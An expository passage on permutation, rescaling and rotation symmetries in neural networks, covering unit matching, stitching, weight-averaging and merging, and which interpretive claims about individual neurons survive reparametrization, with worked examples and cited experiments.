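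Any of these methods gives a table of similarities. For two layers of three units, it might be:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **A2** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **A3** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A1 and B1 are the most similar pair, but matching them limits the total to $0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.8$. Matching A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives $0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.2$, the highest total of the six possible matchings. Finding the matching with the highest total is called the assignment problem, and the Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly without trying every matching.

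Comparing weights in several layers at once is much harder, because reordering one layer changes how the next layer's weights line up. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, note that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They approximate the solution by reordering one layer at a time.

Units don't have to match one to one. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) matched single units with an assignment method. They also looked for several units in one network that together predict a unit in the other, and for groups of units that span similar spaces. Godfrey and colleagues cite this work as early evidence that the units of separately trained networks are not simply reorderings of each other.

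### Can retraining undo a rotation?

In the retraining test described earlier, Godfrey and colleagues found that a network recovered significantly less accuracy after a random rotation than after a random reordering and rescaling. This suggests that a network doesn't work equally well in every basis. If it did, there would be little reason to expect two runs to arrive at the same one.

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) ran a harsher version of this test on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% accuracy. They rotated the first layer's values before the activation function, froze that layer and retrained the rest. Then they did the same to the second layer, and so on through the network. The error rose about as much as when they replaced the same layers with random, untrained ones. Rotating a single layer also raised the error,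 especially deeper in the network.

The choice of basis therefore matters a great deal for these networks. But there could be many good bases, and two runs could still end up in different ones.

### Stitching two networks together

Stitching is a more direct test of whether two separately trained networks match. One cuts two networks, A and B, at a hidden layer, joins the front part of A to the back part of B through a simple map, and trains nothing except that map. The stitching penalty is the average accuracy of the two original networks minus the accuracy of the combined one. If A and B differed only in the order and scale of their units, a map that reorders and rescales units could bring the penalty to zero.

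Godfrey and colleagues stitched together 32 pairs of small convolutional networks, each about 91% accurate on CIFAR-10, using several kinds of map. An unrestricted linear map (which they call affine, though they left out the constant term) came close to the original accuracy. Maps that could only reorder and rescale units lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy at all but one of the layers they tested.

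That is a good result for such a restricted map. The map also did much better than rank-1 maps, which have almost twice as many free dimensions.

The results were worse in a ResNet20, a deeper and narrower network with residual connections. Inside its residual blocks, reordering and rescaling did worse than every other map tested. The penalty was also large in a vision transformer, but those networks were stitched at points with no activation function, where the theory gives no reason to expect reordering to be enough.

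Some stitching methods work without pairing up units. In *Relative Representations*, García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024) normalise each unit's values over a batch, then describe each hidden vector by its cosine similarity to the hidden vectors of a fixed set of reference inputs. Reordering and rescaling the units doesn't change this description. In a task that combined networks trained on different languages, the method worked better than an earlier one that is unaffected by rotations but sensitive to the scales of individual units.

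### Comparing activations directly

Stitching only tests whether the later layers can use what they receive. Procrustes similarity compares all of a layer's activations. The standard version allows the best rotation or reflection. Godfrey and colleagues also define a version that scales each unit's activations to length 1 and allows only reordering. If $\delta$ is the smallest distance that remains between two layers of $d$ units, the similarity is

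$$1 - \frac{\delta}{2\sqrt d},$$

which equals 1 for a perfect match. For two layers of the small convolutional networks, the averages over 32 pairs were:

| | Reordering and rescaling | Rotation or reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Layer 10 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

We should expect some gap, because every reordering is itself a rotation or reflection. By the formula, a score of 0.62 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.71 between matched units, and a score of 0.44 to about 0.38.

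### Averaging the weights of two networks

Reordering also matters when we merge two networks by averaging their weights. Suppose we average the ReLU running example with a copy that computes the same function but has its two units swapped. Every incoming weight becomes $\tfrac12$, both units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2))$, and the output for the input $(3, -2)$ falls from 3 to 1. Averaging units with different scales can also change the function. If a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1 and its copy's are 5 and $\tfrac15$, the averaged weights are 3 and 0.6, which makes the unit's contribution 1.8 times too large.

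Two networks are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low all along the straight line between their weights. For weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the loss barrier is the largest value of

$$L\big(\lambda\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\theta_B\big) - \big(\lambda L(\theta_A) + (1-\lambda)L(\theta_B)\big)$$

as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1.

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that reordering units correctly would remove the barrier between separately trained networks. Han and colleagues write that Entezari's team demonstrated this, but Theus and colleagues call it a conjecture that has been hard to prove. Git Re-Basin, by Ainsworth and colleagues (2022), introduced practical matching methods and removed the barrier for a modified ResNet. According to Brown and colleagues, later work found barriers below 2% error in very wide networks on CIFAR-10, but barriers remained quite large on ImageNet,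 a much larger set of photographs.

The barrier between two networks can be low even when their units don't match well. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet20s of increasing width, up to 32 times the standard width. The barrier after reordering fell with width, but the correlation between matched units hardly changed and stayed far below 1. The barrier also fell when they averaged the networks without reordering them. Even averaging a trained network with a random one did less harm at greater widths. They conclude that wide networks tolerate noise better, so a wide network can still work well after being averaged with another whose units are quite different.

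### Do different runs prefer the same axes?

Brown and colleagues found that, at all but the narrowest widths, units matched better between two untrained, random networks than between two trained ones. They take this as evidence against the idea that training leads to a common set of units.

*Soft Matching Distance* (2023), by contrast, compares convolutional networks with different starting weights, architectures and training images, and finds that their unit axes align better than chance.

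The two results may differ because they use different baselines. Units in an untrained network could match well because many of them respond to the same crude properties of an image, such as its brightness. *Soft Matching Distance* instead gradually rotates a trained network's basis, which changes only the axes and preserves the information in the layer. That seems a better test of whether networks share the same axes, though a match above chance can still be poor.

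Part of the mismatch in later layers seems to come from differences in earlier ones. When Brown and colleagues froze the first two blocks of one network and trained a second network on top of them from a new random start, the units in the later layers matched significantly better. This happened with both a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the rotation test to the residual streams of 12 language models. They matched each coordinate in one model to the most strongly correlated coordinate in another, then measured the correlation on sentences they hadn't used for matching. Several coordinates could share the same partner. The average correlation was 0.27 in the original basis and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is tiny, but it had the same sign in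 all 12 pairs of models. The best rotation they could find did much better than either.

They also followed pairs of models through training. The advantage of the original basis over a rotated one grew from about 0.003 before training, which was not statistically significant, to 0.014 at the end, with most of the increase late in training. This fits the earlier evidence that training can single out axes in the residual stream even though the architecture doesn't.

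### Merging transformers

Transformers need more than reordering because different parts of them have different symmetries. Theus and colleagues use four:

- the units in each feed-forward layer can change order;
- so can the attention heads, which compute separately and add their results together;
- inside each head, any invertible change of basis is allowed as long as the query-key and value-output products stay the same;
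- the residual stream can rotate, once the learned scales in its normalization steps have been absorbed into the neighbouring weights.

They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version with 100 categories, as well as small GPT-2-style language models. The loss barriers between separately trained models were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
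| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching starts from the result of weight matching and adjusts it to reduce the loss of the averaged network. The last two rows differ in whether the method may rotate the residual stream or only reorder its coordinates. Rotation removed the barrier for the image models and cut it by about three-quarters for the language model.

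The rotation that weight matching found looked much like an arbitrary one, with angles spread almost evenly around the circle. So these models' residual streams became compatible without their individual coordinates matching. Results from learned matching also call for some caution, because a rotation of 256 coordinates has 32,640 free parameters and the method tunes them specifically to make the averaged model perform well.

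Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extend this approach to larger models. They add an overall scale for the residual stream. In feed-forward layers that multiply two branches together, they also allow each unit in one branch to be rescaled by any nonzero factor. They transform both networks, whereas earlier methods transform one to fit the other. They report almost no barrier for language models with 160 million parameters, and small barriers for models with billions. A large vision transformer kept more than 69% accuracy on ImageNet everywhere along the line between two models.

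Another way to handle the freedom inside attention heads is to avoid choosing a basis. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) merges the products of the attention matrices, which don't depend on the basis, and then splits the result into separate matrices.

### Why is the match imperfect?

Two networks might represent the same features but spread them over their units differently. One network could have a single unit that responds to curves, while another detects curves with a combination of three units. Elhage and colleagues stress that features often don't line up with units. If this were the whole explanation, a rotation or a general linear map would match the networks much better than reordering. The stitching results fit this well, since networks stitched together with a linear map lost almost no accuracy.

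The Procrustes scores suggest that rotation explains only part of the mismatch. Allowing rotations closes about 40% of the gap between the reordering score and a perfect match in layer 3, but only about 12% in layer 10. The networks may have learned different functions, in which case no change of basis would align them completely. Spare units could also hold different information in each run without affecting the output.

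Layers that differ this much can still be stitched together easily because a linear map can stretch activations as well as rotate them, and because stitching is unaffected by differences along directions that the later layers don't use. Much of the mismatch in the deeper layers may therefore have little effect on how the networks classify images.

The search might also have missed a better matching. This can't explain the low correlations that Brown and colleagues measured or the low Procrustes scores for reordering, because the best matching for a single layer can be computed exactly. It could explain some of the barriers in merging. Li and Shen got lower barriers than earlier methods by transforming both networks, so those methods had missed better alignments.

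It is less clear whether the reorderings themselves were wrong. Theus and colleagues found that learned matching left the order of feed-forward units and attention heads almost unchanged. Weight matching may already have found the right order, or their training method may have been unable to improve it. Li and Shen didn't try to learn these reorderings because they found them hard to optimise.

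## What can be said about a single unit under each symmetry group?

A claim about a unit describes the network's function only if it stays true under every reparametrization. In a ReLU layer, many claims about a unit meet this condition, including which inputs activate it and how removing it changes the output. In a linear layer, only claims about subspaces or the whole map meet it, so nothing can be said about an individual unit.

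### Removing a unit from two versions of one network

Researchers often measure what a unit does by setting its value to zero and seeing how the output changes. In the linear running example, the output is $x_1 + x_2$, and setting unit 1 to zero leaves $x_2$. For the input $(3, -2)$, the output drops from 1 to −2.

In the rewritten version, the hidden values are $2x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$, and the output equals the second. Setting unit 1 to zero leaves the output at 1. The claim "Unit 1 supplies the first input's share of the output" is therefore true of the original network but false of the rewritten one, even though both compute the same function.

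We can still describe the first intervention in both networks as removing $x_1$ and keeping $x_2$. In the original network this means replacing $(h_1, h_2)$ with $(0, h_2)$. In the rewritten one it means replacing both hidden values with $2h_2 - h_1$. For $(3, -2)$ the hidden values 4 and 1 both become −2, and the output is −2, as before. The description has to specify what is kept, because one could also remove $x_1$ and keep $x_1 + x_2$, which leaves the output unchanged.

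With ReLU, the only equivalent versions of the running example are those with the units swapped or rescaled. In all of them, zeroing the unit that takes $x_1$ as input changes the output for $(3, -2)$ from 3 to 0, although this unit is number 2 when the units are swapped.

### Which claims survive

The table shows the results of the same test for other claims. "Yes" means the claim also holds for the unit's counterpart in every equivalent network. The $O(n)$ column is for activation functions that change only the length of the hidden vector.

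| Claim | Reordering and positive rescaling (ReLU) | Reordering and sign flips (tanh) | $O(n)$ | $GL(n)$ (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit's index | No | No | No | No |
| Which inputs make it positive | Yes | Only up to swapping positive and negative | No | No |
| The ranking of inputs by its activation | Yes | Only up to reversal | No | No |
| The effect of setting it to zero | Yes | Yes | No | No |
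| Its incoming weights times its outgoing weights (one hidden layer) | Yes | Yes | Only the sum over all units | Only the sum over all units |
| The size of its activation | No | Yes | No | No |
| The norm of its incoming weights | No | Yes | No | No |
| The effect of setting it to a fixed nonzero value | No | No | No | No |
| The length of the whole hidden vector | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Which inputs give the same hidden vector | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
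| Whether a weighted sum of the layer's values gives a certain quantity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If only reordering is possible, as in the intertwiner group of GELU, everything in the table survives except the index.

The first two columns assume that the weights have no hidden symmetries. In the three-unit example where all the ReLUs can turn around together, a unit that is off inside the triangle in one network is on there in the other, so even the set of inputs that switch it on is undetermined. A group of always-on units belongs in the last column, whatever the activation function.

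Rescaling the units of a ReLU layer can change comparisons between them. For example, it can change whether unit 3 responds more strongly to dogs than unit 5 does, although it can't change whether unit 3 responds more strongly to dogs than to cats. It can also change the ranking of units by average activation, so a better way to find the important units is to rank them by the effect of removing each one.

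### Interventions that survive rescaling

Suppose we set unit 1 of the ReLU running example to 2 instead of zero. For the input $(3, -2)$, the output becomes 2 in the original network and 0.4 in the version with incoming weight 5 and outgoing weight $\tfrac15$. Setting the unit to 2 is a different intervention in each network, because this input normally gives the unit a value of 3 in the first and 15 in the second.

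This problem goes away if we choose the value relative to the unit's own activations. Doubling the activation gives an output of 6 in both networks. We could also set the unit to the value it takes on some other input, or to its average over a dataset.

With a sigmoid, even the effect of zeroing a unit can differ between equivalent versions of the network, because the sign flip changes the output bias. The two versions of the running example, $s(3) + s(-2)$ and $1 - s(-3) + s(-2)$, both give about 1.07, but zeroing unit 1 lowers the first to 0.12 and raises the second to 1.12. Replacing the unit with its average gives the same result in both versions. If the average is $m$ in the first, it is $1 - m$ in the second, where $1 - (1 - m) = m$ takes the place of $1 - s(-3)$.

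Many recent language models use feed-forward layers that multiply two branches together. In these layers, the factor that rescales a unit can be negative, so whether the unit is positive or negative on a given text depends on an arbitrary choice of sign. The unit's zero point and the effect of multiplying its value by some factor do not depend on that choice.

### Rotating a layer and counting the concepts

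All of this concerns which claims are well defined. Whether trained networks put recognisable features on the axes that the activation function fixes is an empirical matter, which the concept-counting experiment by Godfrey and colleagues tests. They counted with network dissection, a method that Bau and colleagues published in 2017. It uses a set of images called Broden, in which people have marked the pixels that belong to various colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each unit (here, one channel of a convolutional layer), the method works as follows:

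1. Run all the images through the network and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed.
2. In each image, mark the region where the unit is above this threshold.
3. Compare these regions with the regions people marked for each concept. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area that either covers.
4. If the score for some concept is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for it.

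The threshold depends only on the order of the unit's activations across inputs, so positive rescaling can't change the result. A sign flip could change it, because the unit's lowest activations would become its highest.

A unit can pass with a score of only 0.04, or 4% overlap, so "interpretable" here means noticeably related to a concept rather than closely matched to it.

Godfrey and colleagues repeated the count in a rotated basis by treating each new coordinate as if it were a unit, leaving the network unchanged. They used a random rotation and partial versions of it to see what happened to the count as the axes gradually turned away from the units.

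Rotating the axes had different effects on the share of detectors in three image classifiers trained on ImageNet. In an ordinary ResNet-50, which has a ReLU at the end of each residual block, the share fell as the axes turned. In a ResNet-50 trained without those final ReLUs, it stayed about the same. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function there, it rose.

The comparison between the two ResNets is the most informative because they differ mainly in that one ReLU, although their unequal starting counts remain a caveat.

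Inside the residual blocks, the share of detectors tended to rise with rotation, which Godfrey and colleagues found surprising. How much this counts against their explanation depends on which convolution the result came from, because most convolutions inside a ResNet-50 block feed into a ReLU but the last one doesn't.

### Moving the axes

Removing an activation function changes both a network's symmetries and what it can compute. A cleaner experiment is to keep the activation function but apply it along different axes. If features line up with units because of the activation function, they should line up with the new axes instead.

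In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct images, on MNIST and CIFAR. Bird designed activation functions that act along chosen directions, few of which coincided with the unit axes. In one network, the layer had 24 units and the activation function singled out 48 directions.

To see where the hidden vectors pointed, Bird took two of the chosen directions and swept a cone through a full turn in the plane containing both. The cone reached about 26 degrees to either side of its centre, and at each angle he measured the share of hidden vectors inside it. If the vectors cluster around the chosen directions, the share peaks each time the cone passes one.

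Before training, the counts were low. After training, they rose and fell with the chosen directions. This pattern did not appear when Bird repeated the sweep with the unit axes or with random directions, apart from one small peak for the unit axes that may have been a coincidence.

The rest of the setup had no preferred axes. The initial weights came from a normal distribution, the optimizer was gradient descent with momentum, and there was no weight penalty or normalization. Bird also left out the activation function just before the layer he measured, so bounds on its output couldn't directly force the values into clusters. These choices make it hard to explain the clustering by anything except the activation functions elsewhere in the network.

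The clustering varied by plane, with the cone containing around 90% of the data at its peaks in some planes and almost none in many others. For some arrangements of the chosen directions, the hidden vectors clustered opposite to those directions instead of along them.

*Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025) compares ordinary tanh with a version that applies tanh only to the vector's length, $\tanh(\lVert z\rVert)\,z/\lVert z\rVert$, and so commutes with every transformation in $O(n)$. The two functions agree along the unit axes and differ slightly between the axes. For example, ordinary tanh sends $(1, 1)$ to about $(0.76, 0.76)$, while the length-only version sends it to about $(0.63, 0.63)$.

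With ordinary tanh, the hidden vectors tended to gather into separate clusters arranged around the axes, while with the length-only version they tended to stay spread out continuously. Variants of leaky ReLU gave a similar contrast. Clustering also went with slightly worse reconstructions, which would be a drawback of having features on the axes, though Bird treats this result as preliminary.

Clusters around an axis don't have to correspond to a concept. Bird looked for "grandmother neurons", units that respond to one recognisable thing, and found some along the activation function's axes. One unit responded to ships and aeroplanes in one direction and to frogs, horses and deer in the other, which Bird read as the presence or absence of sky and water. But he picked these examples by hand and interpreted them from their responses to ten image categories, so another reading, such as "blue",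 might fit just as well. Other units in the same network showed no clear preference.

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, asked whether the usual axes help a network perform its task. They trained 180 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, with an extra objective that pushed one layer towards or away from the axes of a reference network. For every layer tested, the networks pushed towards the reference axes were more accurate than those pushed away, and the gap grew with depth.

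This fits the view that some axes work better than others when the activation function is fixed. But the reference was itself a trained network, so copying it could help for other reasons. The alignment measure also depends on the layer's overall geometry, so the gain may not come from the axes alone.

### Units in language models

A feed-forward layer of a transformer applies its nonlinearity to a set of inner units, then multiplies the result by a matrix that writes into the residual stream. The nonlinearity fixes the axes of the inner units, but nothing comparable fixes the coordinates of the layer's output. If features tend to align with fixed axes, they should be easier to find in the inner units than in the output coordinates.

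Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, on the task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They looked for circuits, small sets of units that preserve the model's preference for the right verb when every other unit is fixed at its average value.

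Circuits of inner units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. With a better method for scoring each unit's contribution, around 200 inner units reproduced the preference almost perfectly. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features are about the same size. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to describe the model's activations with a small number of active features at a time.

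Arora and colleagues suggest that the inner units do better because the nonlinearity makes their axes special. This is plausible, but the reason may instead be that there are several times as many inner units as output coordinates, which gives each one more room to specialise. Rotating the inner values and repeating the search would distinguish between the two explanations.

They also show that one unit can have a consistent effect. On 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they multiplied the activation of a single unit in layer 23 by factors between 0 and 2. This changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions. Because they multiplied the activation instead of setting it to a fixed number, the result doesn't depend on how the unit is scaled.

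In the residual stream, by contrast, the coordinates have a slight advantage over rotated ones even though the function doesn't fix them. de Varda and colleagues found this advantage when they compared 12 language models with each other and with brain scans of people reading the same sentences. For the brain comparison, they paired each small region of the scan with the coordinate that predicted it best. A random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, and every model showed a drop in both.

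The match with linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is, also declined with rotation, though all these effects are small.

### Does the symmetry group justify studying neurons?

In their abstract, Godfrey and colleagues speculate that the ReLU group may justify the common practice of interpreting individual units instead of arbitrary combinations of them. They are more confident in their conclusion, where they present the dissection results as experimental evidence for this idea.

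The symmetry group of a ReLU layer partly justifies interpreting single units. If the network's weights are identifiable up to that group, the network's function and architecture determine which inputs activate each unit. In a linear layer, the inputs that make a coordinate positive also depend on an arbitrary choice among equivalent sets of weights.

But the intertwiner group can't show that units are worth interpreting. An untrained ReLU network with random weights has the same intertwiner group as a trained one, and nobody would expect its units to represent much. Any meaning the units have must come from training, so finding it requires experiments.

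A unit that the function fixes can also respond to several unrelated things. Suppose an alarm computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, where $x_1$ measures smoke and $x_2$ measures the sound of breaking glass. A network with one hidden unit can compute this, and the function fixes that unit up to scale. The unit responds to both fires and burglaries because the task treats them alike. Superposition can produce the same effect even when the task gives no reason to combine the features, since features that rarely occur together can share a unit with little interference.

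A meaningful quantity can also lack a unit of its own. In the ReLU running example, let $x_1$ be a household's income from wages and $x_2$ its income from rent. Each unit represents one source of income, and the output depends only on their total, which lies along the direction $(1, 1)$ in activation space. Total income is as meaningful as either source, but no unit represents it.

Claims about directions like this one, like claims about units, can depend on how the units are scaled. If we multiply unit 1's activation by 5, a weighted sum of the layer's values still gives the total, but the output weights become $\tfrac15$ and 1, so the total's direction is no longer at 45 degrees to unit 1's axis.

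De Varda and colleagues point out that units with several meanings don't prove the axes arbitrary, because a unit can respond to several things and still favour particular information more than a random mixture of units would. They also separate two reasons for calling an axis special, which are that it recurs in independently trained systems and that it matches something interpretable, and either could be true without the other.

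### The case for coordinate-free interpretation

The opposite position is that interpretation should never depend on the choice of coordinates. On this view, conclusions should stay the same if we re-describe a layer's values in any reversible way and undo the change before the next layer. The re-description can be nonlinear, such as replacing the two hidden values of the running example with the length and angle of the hidden vector.

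This is a much stricter test than any in the table, because ReLU's axes no longer count as special, but some structure remains. In the ReLU running example, $(3, -2)$ and $(3, -7)$ give the same hidden vector, and all inputs with two negative coordinates share another. No re-description can separate inputs that share a hidden vector, because the layer has discarded the difference between them. The number of independent ways small changes to the input can affect the hidden vector is also unchanged. It is two where both coordinates are positive, one where only one is positive, and zero where both are negative.

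The appeal of this position is that it rules out conclusions that merely reflect how someone stored the weights. It also makes sense when comparing different architectures. A network of leaky ReLU units with slope $s$ on the negative side can compute the running example too, since

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \frac{L(x) + s\,L(-x)}{1 - s^2},$$

where $L$ is leaky ReLU. It uses four units instead of two, and each of them responds to both positive and negative inputs. So even the units that a function fixes are fixed only relative to an architecture.

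But for a particular ReLU network, demanding this much invariance discards things we could have known. Most reversible re-descriptions aren't reparametrizations, because they don't produce a ReLU network of the same shape. The function and architecture together can determine that one unit switches on at $x_1 = 0$, and there is no reason to ignore this just because a description in lengths and angles would hide it. De Varda and colleagues make a similar point about common methods for comparing models with brains. These methods give the same score after any rotation, so they can't detect whether the axes agree.

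The larger problem is sparsity, because if any coordinates are allowed, we can choose ones that make the connections between two layers sparse. In a network whose activation functions allow any rotation, *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* uses the singular value decomposition to rewrite a middle weight matrix so that each unit connects to at most one unit in the next layer. The network still computes exactly the same function, and repeating the rewrite on alternate layers removes close to half the weights in a deep network.

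In a network where we can choose the axes freely, finding one-to-one connections tells us about our choice of basis, although rotation doesn't change the singular values. We can't choose the axes this freely for the inner units of a language model, so finding that 200 of those units are enough for a task is informative. We couldn't state that result in a fully coordinate-free analysis.
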